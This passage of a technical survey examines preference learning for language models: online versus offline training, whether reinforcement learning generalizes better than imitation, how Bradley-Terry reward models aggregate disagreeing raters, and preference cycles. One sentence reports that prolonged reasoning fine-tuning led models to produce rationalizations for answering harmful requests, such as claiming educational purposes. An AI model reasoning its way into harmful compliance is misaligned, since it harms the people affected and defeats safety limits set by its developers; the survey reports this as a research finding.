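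It is hard to see why. The reward model learns about raters only from the comparisons, so its scores cannot contain more information about raters than the comparisons do. The policy's new answers don't add any such information, because no person judges them.

Swamy and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, offline and online training produce the same policy. Any policy can serve as a reward model by scoring each answer with its log-probability. Suppose that the available reward models are exactly the ones obtained this way from the available policies. Both methods then begin by minimizing the same Bradley-Terry loss over the same set of functions. If $\hat\pi$ is the best policy that offline training can find, the best reward model is therefore $\hat r(x,y) = \log\hat\pi(y\mid x)$.

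Online training continues with reinforcement learning, which here maximizes the average reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. The best policy for that goal gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{\hat r}$:

$$\pi_{\text{online}}(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\hat r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\hat r(x,y')}}=\frac{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}\hat\pi(y'\mid x)}=\hat\pi(y\mid x)$$

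The last step works because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. Reinforcement learning has only recovered the policy that offline training had already found.

The proof requires the two sets of functions to match and each training step to find the exact optimum. Matching sets are a plausible assumption because developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy. A second theorem covers DPO and the usual KL penalty, and adds the requirement that the network can represent the best policies. Neither theorem depends on how many comparisons there are or which answers they cover.

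A third theorem shows that if SPIN, the self-play method, uses a linear loss instead of the logistic one, its average update is identical to that of SFT on demonstrations. SPIN's extra term is the average of $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own answers, which equals $\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)$. This gradient is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1.

### Online and offline training on the same comparisons

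In experiments, the two methods do not produce equally good policies. Swamy and colleagues compared them on OpenAI's task of summarizing Reddit posts, using open Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They ran SFT first and started all other training from the resulting model. For offline training, they ran DPO on human comparisons. For online training, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, and ranked the summaries with the reward model. They then ran DPO with the top summary as the chosen answer and the bottom one as the rejected answer. Both methods used the same optimizer and settings, so only the training pairs differed.

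With GPT-4o as the judge, summaries from online training had the higher win rate, and the difference stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points when the team varied the number of comparisons. Online training also improved a policy already trained with DPO on the same comparisons, and improved it more than a second pass of DPO did. To check that the gains were not specific to GPT-4o's judgments, the team computed the training objective, which rewards fitting the data and staying close to the starting model, and online training did better on that too.

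### Rival explanations

Swamy and colleagues consider five other explanations for the gap. One is that a policy learns more from its own answers than from other models' answers. They reply that the policy's own answers contain no new information about raters, and that in principle one could compute the best policy for a reward model without sampling. This is their weakest reply, because information can be present in a dataset and still be hard to extract.

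Another explanation, that offline training fails to keep the policy close to the starting model, does not seem to account for the whole gap. In earlier work, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrowed the gap without closing it, and SimPO performs well without such a penalty. The gap also appeared in the team's own experiments, where both methods used the same penalty.

An easier optimization problem does not seem to explain why online training did better. The optimizer was the same, but redundant data can still make a solution easier to find, just as extra digits make a Sudoku easier even when the original ones already determine the answer. If online training had benefited in this way, more redundant data should have helped more. The team nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training, and the win rate barely changed.

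A reward model might make better use of varied data than a policy can. To test this, the team replaced the human comparisons, which cover summaries from many sources, with GPT-4o comparisons between summaries from the SFT model alone. Online training still improved the policy already trained with DPO, but when it started from the SFT model, it only matched offline DPO. The team expected this because the reward model was relabeling the same kind of summaries. The result would also be expected if training on the policy's own answers were what mattered, because offline training used them too in this experiment.

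The last rival explanation is that reward models generalize better than policies, and the evidence supported it. On comparisons held out from training, an ordinary reward model predicted the choices better than a policy whose log-probabilities were used as scores. Adding DPO's reference model made the predictions even worse. The three methods ranked in the same order when used to pick the best of many new summaries. But this doesn't explain why reward models generalize better, since all the models were trained from the same network on the same data.

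### Simple judges and complicated writers

Swamy and colleagues therefore propose that the reward is simpler than the policy. Judging a path through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. If the same is true of summaries, and if networks learn simple rules from less data, then a reward model can get close to the raters' rule with relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons by accident.

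This is compatible with the theorems, because they assume that training finds the exact best fit, whereas networks trained on limited data tend to settle on simple fits. A function can be simple as a reward and complicated as a policy. With the entropy objective, the best policy chooses token $a$ after the text so far, $s$, with probability

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\;\propto\sum_{y\text{ beginning with }s,\,a}e^{r(x,y)}$$

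The sum runs over every possible way to finish the answer. A policy's choice of first word depends on all of them, while a reward model only has to score one finished answer. A policy's reward can be computed with a logarithm, but finding the policy for a given reward requires reinforcement learning.

The team found some evidence that summaries are easy to judge. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size, and much larger ones were no better.

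If this explanation is right, online training should also lose its advantage when judging is as complicated as writing. One test used two-word summaries, where a policy has almost nothing to plan, and online training improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. Another test replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. Scoring a summary this way requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can write it down. Online training brought no improvement in this test. A second pass of DPO still raised the score slightly, so the policy had not reached a ceiling.

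These predictions held, but other explanations also fit the results. Many of the 25 two-word summaries of a post were probably identical, which would leave online training with little to compare. A reward model that never sees the reference summary for a new post also cannot reliably predict a summary's ROUGE-L score, and an inaccurate reward model would not help the policy under any theory.

The evidence is also narrow, because nearly all of it comes from summarizing Reddit posts with models of at most 6.9 billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged most of the results. The gap should vanish with unlimited comparisons, but Swamy and colleagues did not see it shrink in the range they could test. They say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others they considered.

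More importantly for the dispute over data, the study tested two ways of using comparisons and did not test comparisons against demonstrations. If the explanation is right, a developer who already has comparisons should train a reward model on them, but this doesn't show that the developer should have bought comparisons instead of demonstrations. The same reasoning also favors inferring a reward from demonstrations over plain SFT, and Swamy and colleagues cite work on this in support.

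### Models that can judge but not write

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, agree that a policy trained with DPO usually judges answers worse than a separate reward model, but they deny that this is because the policy also has to learn to write them. Because DPO scores only the change in an answer's probability, a policy can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still almost never write a correct one. For a score gap of $\delta$ between correct and incorrect answers, the total probability of correct answers need not grow by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that is about 22,000. A model that started with a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a correct answer could learn to rank every answer correctly and still write a correct one only once in 45 million attempts.

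They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, a policy with 1 billion parameters could not produce a single valid route, but it picked the valid route 99.3% of the time on new maps, slightly more often than a separate reward model (98.0%).

Razin and colleagues instead blame the policy's sensitivity to exact wording. As in SFT, raising the probability of one word lowers that of its synonyms. In one test, they trained models to prefer four expressions of agreement over four of disagreement. On paraphrases of these answers, separate reward models chose correctly every time, but policies did so only about 2% of the time. In more realistic tests, separate reward models were better at judging paraphrased and translated answers, while policies did as well or better on a new subject such as code.

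This weakens one step in Swamy's argument, since the difference in held-out accuracy may not come from the difficulty of writing. It doesn't account for the whole advantage of online training, which Razin and colleagues did not test. Both accounts give developers a reason to train a separate reward model, but Razin's would still apply to tasks that are no easier to judge than to do.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that training a reward model can take less data than DPO. When the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features and is estimated from $n$ comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model fitted to use only a few features can reduce the error to about $k\log d/n$. If 5 of 1,000 features matter, the numerators are 1,000 and about 35, ignoring constants. But the advantage can reverse. RLHF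 does at least as well as DPO, even with unlimited data, if the policy network is too limited to represent the best policy, but DPO does at least as well as RLHF if the reward model is too limited instead.

### Whether reinforcement learning generalizes better than imitation

If a judge is easier to learn than a writer, training against a judge should also carry over better to new situations than imitation does. The best-known evidence is from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, with the new values given in the prompt. Starting from the same model, reinforcement learning raised the success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while more SFT lowered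 it to 3.4%. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and was tested with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, and SFT lowered it to 1.3%.

A program supplied the reward in both tasks, so these results don't involve human comparisons. The gain in the card game also depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback. The gain was about 6 points with ten rounds of feedback and half a point with one. Chu and colleagues still needed demonstrations, because reinforcement learning failed completely without an SFT stage. It also failed to restore performance when the SFT stage had gone on too long.

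Several groups have since traced SFT's failure to the demonstrations. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, pointed out that the rule in the prompt never changed during training, so the model had no reason to read it. They checked this by announcing a new rule but scoring answers by the old one. A Llama model trained on bare answers then succeeded 68% of the time, almost as often as in the original game. They then varied the rules in the demonstrations and added worked reasoning:

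| Training of the Llama model | Original rule | Face cards count 5 | Face cards count 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers, one rule | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT on reasoning, one rule | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

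SFT with better demonstrations beat reinforcement learning on everything except the five-card game. However, the worked reasoning in those demonstrations came from a model that had been trained with reinforcement learning on the same game, and the team had discarded its wrong answers.

SFT can also look worse than it is if training stops early. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 worked math solutions. After one pass, it had improved at math but had gained little in other subjects and become worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%, and on programming problems from 37.5% to 55.1%. Weaker models gained much less from the same data, and poor solutions made even strong models worse. The training also made models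 less safe. They began to produce reasoning that justified answering harmful requests, for instance on the grounds that the answer was for educational purposes.

The amount of data matters too. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on math with reinforcement learning (RL), and its average score on other kinds of reasoning rose from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did not match this, but RL had used eight attempts per problem. When SFT used as many solutions, about 138,000 including wrong ones, it generalized about as well. It did better than RL when 90% of the solutions came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model.

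So imitation can generalize as well as reinforcement learning, but in the experiments by Lin's and Hou's teams, the best demonstrations came from models that had already improved through reinforcement learning against a judge.

Reinforcement learning may add little once the demonstrations are good enough. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a model to diagnose simulated failures in AI training runs. After supervised fine-tuning on 1,200 demonstrations, reinforcement learning produced no detectable gain on familiar kinds of problems and a gain of 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones. The model's remaining errors were mostly the same in every attempt, which probably gave it little to learn from.

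*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) compares judging with writing more directly. One model learned by reinforcement learning from the verdicts of a 20-billion-parameter judge, and another learned by SFT from answers written by a 120-billion-parameter model. Training on the smaller model's verdicts worked better than training on the larger model's answers, especially in math, where SFT made the model worse. The paper attributes that decline to SFT overwriting older abilities. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2026) offers a reason why reinforcement learning does less of this. Among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting model, whereas SFT can move the model arbitrarily far away. Part of the advantage of using the judge may therefore come from the model keeping more of its earlier abilities, rather than from what it learned from the verdicts.

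## The case that one score misrepresents raters who disagree

A reward model gives each answer a single score, even if the people who supplied the comparisons want different things. Often no set of scores can then reproduce all their choices, so training produces a compromise. Critics of the Bradley-Terry model argue that this compromise amounts to a voting rule that no developer deliberately chose, and that it can work against the people with the most at stake.

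### Fitting scores by counting wins

Suppose someone asks a chat model what color to paint a front door, and the possible answers are red, green and blue. Two raters prefer red to green and green to blue. Three other raters prefer blue to red and red to green. If each rater compares every pair once, they make 15 choices, of which red wins 7, blue 6 and green 2. The Bradley-Terry scores that fit these choices best are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green:

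| Comparison | Raters who agree | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red beats green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue beats green | 60% | 78% |
| Red beats blue | 40% | 58% |

All three predictions are wrong by about 18 percentage points, and the model predicts that most raters will choose red over blue when most choose blue. For each color, however, the errors cancel. For example, the model underestimates how often red beats green and overestimates, by the same amount, how often red beats blue. It therefore predicts 0.82 + 0.58 = 1.4 wins per rater for red, or 7 in all, which is red's actual total.

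The errors always cancel in this way. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of raters who choose answer $a$ over answer $b$, and suppose that raters compare all pairs equally often and that each answer can have any score. The loss is lowest where its slope with respect to every score $r_a$ is zero, which means that

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_b)=\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)$$

The left side is the number of wins per rater that the model predicts for $a$, and the right side is the observed number. Adding 1/2 to both sides, as if each answer also tied with itself, turns the left side into $f(r_a)$, where $f(t)=\sum_b\sigma(t-r_b)$ and the sum runs over all the answers. The function $f$ is the same for every answer and rises with $t$, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score.

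The Borda count ranks options by their wins against all the others. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Zermelo, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, derived its consequences for RLHF. *Hidden context* is their term for anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or instructions. Given enough comparisons and equal sampling of pairs, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, whatever the hidden context. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove the same for DPO, where the ranking appears in how much training changes each answer's probability.

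### Majority choice and average benefit

A majority vote would pick blue, since three of the five raters prefer it to both other colors, but red has the highest fitted score. If the SFT model is equally likely to suggest either color and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy suggests red more than 20 times as often as blue.

Red is a defensible winner, because no rater puts it last and two put blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favoring broadly acceptable answers over ones that a narrow majority prefers, and they mention the classic complaint that it therefore favors bland answers. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups of raters who compare summaries. The first group values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second values short summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The third values medium summaries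 at 1 and the others at 0. If raters always choose the summary they value more, medium summaries win two thirds of their comparisons with long ones and two thirds with short ones, although medium summaries have an average value of 1 and the other two have an average of 1.33.

The ranking of two answers also depends on other answers that seem irrelevant. If raters had compared only red and blue, blue would have won 3 to 2. Adding green, which every rater likes less than red, puts red ahead. The three raters who want blue could put it back in first place by claiming to prefer green to red. Blue would then win 6 comparisons, green 5 and red 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. Paid contractors probably have little reason to do so, but users who rate a product they rely on might.

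Many economists would instead pick the answer with the highest average benefit. Suppose the two raters who want red value it at 1, green at 0.5 and blue at 0, while the three who want blue value it at 1, red at 0.9 and green at 0. Red then has the highest average, 0.94 against 0.60 for blue. Now suppose the two value red at 1, green at 0.9 and blue at 0.8, while the three value blue at 1, red at 0.1 and green at 0. Blue then has the highest average, 0.92 against 0.46 for red. The raters make the same 15 choices in both cases, so no method that uses only their choices can pick the answer with the highest average in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this limit holds in general.

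They also prove that the fitted ranking can be wrong about average benefit even where majorities are right. For example, when the three raters care a lot about blue, the fit puts red first, even though for every pair of colors, most raters choose the one with the higher average.

The fitted ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The two rankings can differ when some answers divide raters more than others.

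### How an intense minority disappears

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, American aid for low-income students. Suppose that 20% of users have low incomes and gain 10 points each from the information, while the other 80% lose 1 point each because it gets in their way. The average benefit is $0.2\times10-0.8\times1=1.2$ points, so the chatbot should include it.

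But 80% of users choose the answer that leaves out the grant, so it scores higher by $\ln 4$, or 1.39. The gap would be the same even if the low-income students gained 1,000 points each. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the best policy is about a million times as likely to leave out the grant as to mention it.

The Borda count doesn't reflect how strongly raters feel. If a rater always picks the answer they prefer, their contribution to an answer's count depends only on how many other answers they like less. Ignoring strength of feeling also has an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a method that gave full weight to extreme preferences could cater to whoever holds the most extreme ones, which might be dangerous.

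### Overruling a unanimous preference

When every answer can have any score, the fitted scores at least preserve unanimous preferences. If all raters prefer A to B and each ranks answers consistently, anyone who prefers B to a third answer also prefers A to it, so A has more wins than B and gets a higher score.

Real reward models compute scores from an answer's features, and this can break the guarantee. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests such models against two requirements from voting theory. *Pareto optimality* requires that if every rater prefers A to B, A scores higher. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if the model can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, its scores follow that ranking. Ge and colleagues proved that a reward computed as a weighted sum of fixed features can fail both requirements,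 with the Bradley-Terry loss or almost any other convex loss.

In a version of their counterexample with named features, answers differ in detail and warmth. Two thirds of raters value an answer by its detail plus its warmth, and one third want as little detail as possible. Answer A has detail 2 and warmth 1, B has 1 and 1, and C has 0 and 0. The larger group ranks them A, B, C and the smaller group ranks them C, B, A, so raters split two to one on every pair. The best fit spaces the scores evenly, at about 0.94, 0.47 and 0. A and B differ only by one unit of detail, so that unit must be worth 0.47. This accounts for all of B's score, so warmth gets a weight of zero.

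Now suppose each answer has a near-copy, and the copy of C has slightly less detail ($-0.01$) and slightly more warmth ($0.02$). Both groups prefer this copy to C. Near-copies produce almost the same comparisons as the originals, so the weights barely change, and the copy scores lower than C because it has less detail. The larger group's ranking is also the majority's ranking on every pair, so the fit fails both requirements. The error is a score gap of about 0.005, too small to matter much in training, and the theorem does not show how large such errors get in practice.

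A more flexible reward model does not remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and bounded weights. They explain that when raters disagree, large score gaps increase the loss, so fitting the model produces large gaps mainly for the kinds of difference that are most common or largest. A rare difference on which everyone agrees can then have too little effect on the scores.

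However, their proofs need more answers as the model grows. For a hidden layer of width 100, the construction uses about 1.5 million answers, and the raters disagree about every pair but one. Smaller counterexamples may exist. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the networks behind language models. Nobody has shown how often trained reward models contradict a preference that all raters share.

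Richer features can make disagreement harder to fit. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The first comes from features too coarse to tell answers apart, and it shrinks as the features improve. The second comes from choices that no single score could reproduce, and it tends to grow as the features improve, because a model that distinguishes more answers also has to fit more of the disagreements about them. In tests on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the sum of the two was often lowest with a medium number of features.

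### Majorities of one

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works so well if its reward models fail tests like these. They answer that developers usually collect only one label per pair. If exactly one rater labels each pair of answers to a prompt, every share $p(a,b)$ is 0 or 1, and an answer's Borda count is the number of answers it beat. An answer that beat all the others therefore has the most wins and gets the highest score. Xiao and colleagues prove that, under this condition and when each answer's score can be set independently, reward modeling satisfies both pairwise majority consistency and *Condorcet consistency*, which requires that an answer that beats every other by majority come first.

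Each majority in this theorem is a single person. Suppose one rater, chosen independently at random, labels each pair of door colors. Blue wins both of its comparisons with probability $0.6\times0.6$, or 36%, and red wins both of its comparisons with probability 40%. In the remaining 24% of cases, each color wins once and all three get the same score. Blue, the color most raters want, therefore comes first less often than red. A network trained on many similar prompts also pools their labels, which probably restores the original percentages and therefore the Borda ranking.

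The condition also requires a label for every pair of answers, but many datasets contain only one pair per prompt. In InstructGPT's data, one rater ranked all the answers to a prompt, so the theorem implies only that the scores can reproduce that rater's ranking. If the labels form a preference cycle, the fit can still violate Pareto optimality.

For developers who collect several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend training only on the majority vote for each pair. The scores then follow the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority. Blue would come first, with two majority wins to red's one. If every rater ranks all the answers and each answer has its own score, this method also satisfies Pareto optimality. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers already reduce their labels to majority votes. But doing so counts a vote of 51 to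 49 the same as a unanimous one, and the students who need the grant still lose.

### How much benefit comparisons can lose

Since no method can always find the answer with the highest average benefit, theorists ask how far short a method can fall. They measure this by *distortion*, the highest average benefit any policy could achieve divided by the average benefit the method's policy achieves, in the worst case consistent with the choices. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang derived bounds on distortion in 2025, which Halpern and colleagues summarize. In their analysis, each rater values every answer between 0 and 1 and follows the Bradley-Terry model, with the gaps in value multiplied by a constant $\eta$. A large $\eta$ means raters reliably notice small differences.

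If each rater makes a single comparison and $\eta$ is large, every method has a distortion of at least about $\eta/2$. A method that optimizes pairwise preferences without scores achieves this minimum. For a policy trained on a Bradley-Terry reward without a KL penalty, the worst-case distortion is at least about $\eta$ and at most a constant times $\eta^2$.

A small example shows where the loss comes from. Let $\eta$ be 10, and suppose that 20% of raters value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0. The other 80% value A at 0 and B at 0.052. The first group almost always chooses A. The second group barely cares, but chooses B 63% of the time. B therefore wins 50.2% of all choices, so a policy trained without a KL penalty always writes B, which gives raters an average benefit of 0.042. Always writing A would give them 0.2, almost five times as much.

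These bounds describe worst cases, and the results with real preferences may be much better. But a developer who has only one anonymous choice from each rater cannot tell from the data whether a given case is bad.

### What a second choice by the same rater reveals

When raters split evenly between two answers, asking each of them a second time shows whether individual raters are unsure or the group is divided into camps. Binary choices can reveal such camps if the dataset records which choices came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues report that when each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, one comparison per rater is not enough to identify the mix of rater types, but two are, under mild conditions. Asking raters for the best of three answers can also identify the mix in some models, and the time a rater takes to choose gives some information about how strong the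 preference is.

Shirali and colleagues use linked choices to correct DPO. Suppose half of raters see a score gap of 4 between two answers and the other half see none. The average gap is 2, for which the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 88% choose the better answer. The actual figure is 74%, halfway between 98% and 50%, and a standard fit turns it into a gap of only 1.05. Disagreement pulls the percentage toward 50%, so the fit underestimates the average gap. A better approximation is

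$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)]\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u(\Delta_u)$$

where $\Delta_u$ is the gap for rater $u$, $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap, and $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the logistic function. For this example it gives 72%. The variance has to come from pairs of choices by the same rater, and Shirali and colleagues prove that the usual kinds of estimator cannot learn it from anonymous choices.

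Learning the average exactly takes much more data. Suppose one member of each group labels every pair. If they choose independently and follow the Bradley-Terry model, then

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose A})}{P(\text{all choose B})}=\prod_u e^{\Delta_u}=\exp\Big(\sum_u\Delta_u\Big)$$

The log-odds of a unanimous verdict therefore equal the sum of the groups' gaps, and dividing by the number of groups gives the average gap. But the method discards every pair on which the groups disagree, which is half the pairs in the example above. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any loss that trains the policy directly must also discard these pairs if it is to find the best policy reliably.

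They tested this method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated groups, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Reward models trained on anonymous choices ordered pairs of answers by the true average reward 89.6% of the time, and those trained on unanimous choices did so 93.9% of the time. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. They produced the unanimous labels by repeatedly sampling the groups' choices until all three agreed, which would be expensive with real people. Using a separate reward model instead of DPO improved accuracy about five times as much as correcting for disagreement did, at least with these groups.

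### Rewards with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model output a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, the network outputs a mean and a variance for each answer, and Thurstone's Gaussian formula uses them to calculate the chance that A beats B. In another, the network assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. A wide distribution suggests that raters judge the answer differently.

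They tried both on HH-RLHF, where some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained on the combined data does not know which instruction applied. The share of variation in scores that the answers themselves explained was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined, so the mean-and-variance version detected the conflict. The team then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

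| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful answer to a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| List of scores, ranked by average | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, ranked by low end | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

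The last row shows the results of ranking answers by the 1st percentile of their score distributions. An answer that is helpful but harmful has a wide distribution, so its 1st percentile is low. Ranking this way halved the rate at which the model preferred harmful answers, but made it 2 points worse at judging helpfulness.

The method protects people an answer would hurt, but not people it would help. Information about the Pell Grant also divides users, but its lowest scores come from the majority, who find it mildly annoying, so a cautious chatbot would still leave it out. The estimated spread also depends on the assumed shape of the distributions, given what Shirali and colleagues proved about anonymous choices. A developer who knows that two sets of instructions conflict can simply train a separate reward model for each.

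### Separate rewards for separate groups

A developer who knows which group each rater belongs to can train a reward model for each group. Shirali and colleagues suggest averaging the groups' scores, relabeling the comparisons with the average, and then running DPO on the new labels. This uses all the data but requires training and storing several models.

Averaging scores gives more consistent raters more influence, because their score gaps are wider. The career counselor and the tired contractor hold the same opinions, but the counselor would have seven times the influence. Comparisons also leave the zero point of each group's scores arbitrary, so a rule such as "help the group that is worst off" has no fixed meaning. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, weighted averages are the only way of combining scores that avoids this second problem. They also say that the choice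 of weights is a social and political question, and that a policymaker might reasonably give disadvantaged people more weight.

A developer can also keep the groups' rewards separate. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that show several answers, pick the policy that matches a user's stated preference, or draw at random from a mixture of policies. Some methods estimate a reward for each user from a handful of choices. The Pell Grant problem largely disappears if the chatbot can find out who needs the grant. But Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. It also doesn't help when everyone has to get the same answer, as with rules on dangerous requests.

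### Changing the weights or the rule

Some remedies keep a single score and change which comparisons count most. Hollender and Kraiczy show that a weighted-sum reward satisfies Pareto optimality if at least two raters have different preferences, the comparisons cover every direction of difference between answers equally, and all the differences have the same length. If the lengths vary with direction, the guarantee can fail. Developers can equalize the lengths by rescaling, but covering all directions may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest this for future research and have not tested it on a language model.

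Pairwise majority consistency fails even with such ideal data, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is always desirable. If 51% of votes go one way and 49% the other, the requirement forces the reward to follow the 51% entirely, and a shift of two points would reverse it. A developer may prefer a reward that lies between the two.

Another reweighting method corrects for near-duplicate answers, which language models produce in large numbers. In the front door example, three rewordings of the blue answer would be enough to put blue first, with 13.5 wins to red's 13, if raters split evenly between the rewordings. Halpern and colleagues describe a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that gives less weight to answers with many similar answers around them, so adding another rewording barely changes the scores. The developer still has to decide how to measure similarity.

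Ge and colleagues go further and don't minimize a loss on comparisons at all. Their rule considers the answers that a weighted-sum reward could rank first without overruling a unanimous preference, and gives first place to the one that beats the most other answers by majority vote. It then fills each lower place in the same way. The rule satisfies both of their requirements. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) writes such requirements as constraints in a linear program, so that any solution the program finds satisfies them. Both approaches need to know which answer the majority prefers in each pair, but most RLHF datasets record only one rater's choice per pair.

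## The case that preferences need not form a ranking

No set of scores can reproduce a preference cycle, in which raters choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Critics who take such cycles seriously think developers should model the comparisons directly instead of looking for better scores.

### How cycles arise

A single rater can produce a cycle by weighing different qualities in different pairs. Suppose the rater compares three summaries of a news article. Summary A reads best but has two small errors, B reads less well and has one, and C is dull and has none. When two summaries differ by only one error, the rater picks the better written one, but when they differ by two, the rater picks the more accurate one. A therefore beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The psychologist Amos Tversky described choices of this kind in 1969.

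Some researchers would blame the instructions for cycles in a rater's preferences. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) considers an annotator who judges two pairs of sentences by grammar and the third by fluency. It treats the resulting cycle as a sign of a compromised evaluation. A fixed criterion might remove that cycle, but it is harder to fix one when raters are asked only which answer is better, because they then have to weigh several qualities against each other.

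A group's preferences can form a cycle even if every member's preferences are consistent. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three people, shown here with the options relabeled. Ana ranks them A, B, C, Bob ranks them C, A, B, and Carla ranks them B, C, A. Ana and Bob prefer A to B, Ana and Carla prefer B to C, and Bob and Carla prefer C to A. Each option beats one rival two times in three and loses to the other just as often. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections. The Marquis de Condorcet formalized it in 1785.

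Raters don't need strong views on every pair for a cycle to arise. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes three equally large groups. One always prefers A to B, another always prefers B to C, and the last always prefers C to A. On every other pair, each group chooses at random. Overall, raters again choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time.

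### What a Bradley-Terry fit makes of a cycle

The best Bradley-Terry fit matches each answer's total number of wins. In this example all three answers win equally often, so they get the same score, and the model predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is 0.693 per comparison, the same as for a model that has learned nothing. A model that gave the more often preferred answer in each pair a two-thirds chance of winning would have a loss of 0.637.

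When answers' scores tie exactly, the best RLHF policy keeps the SFT model's probabilities. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that in practice, randomness in training would leave one answer with a slightly higher score. If the KL penalty is weak, this small gap makes the policy strongly favor that answer, even though raters as a group don't prefer it.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent which answer the majority prefers in every pair if and only if those majority preferences contain no cycle. The front-door example had no cycle, so some scores do put blue first, as the majority wanted, but minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss does not produce them. If there were a cycle, changing the loss would not help, because no scores could match the majority on every pair.

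### How often cycles occur

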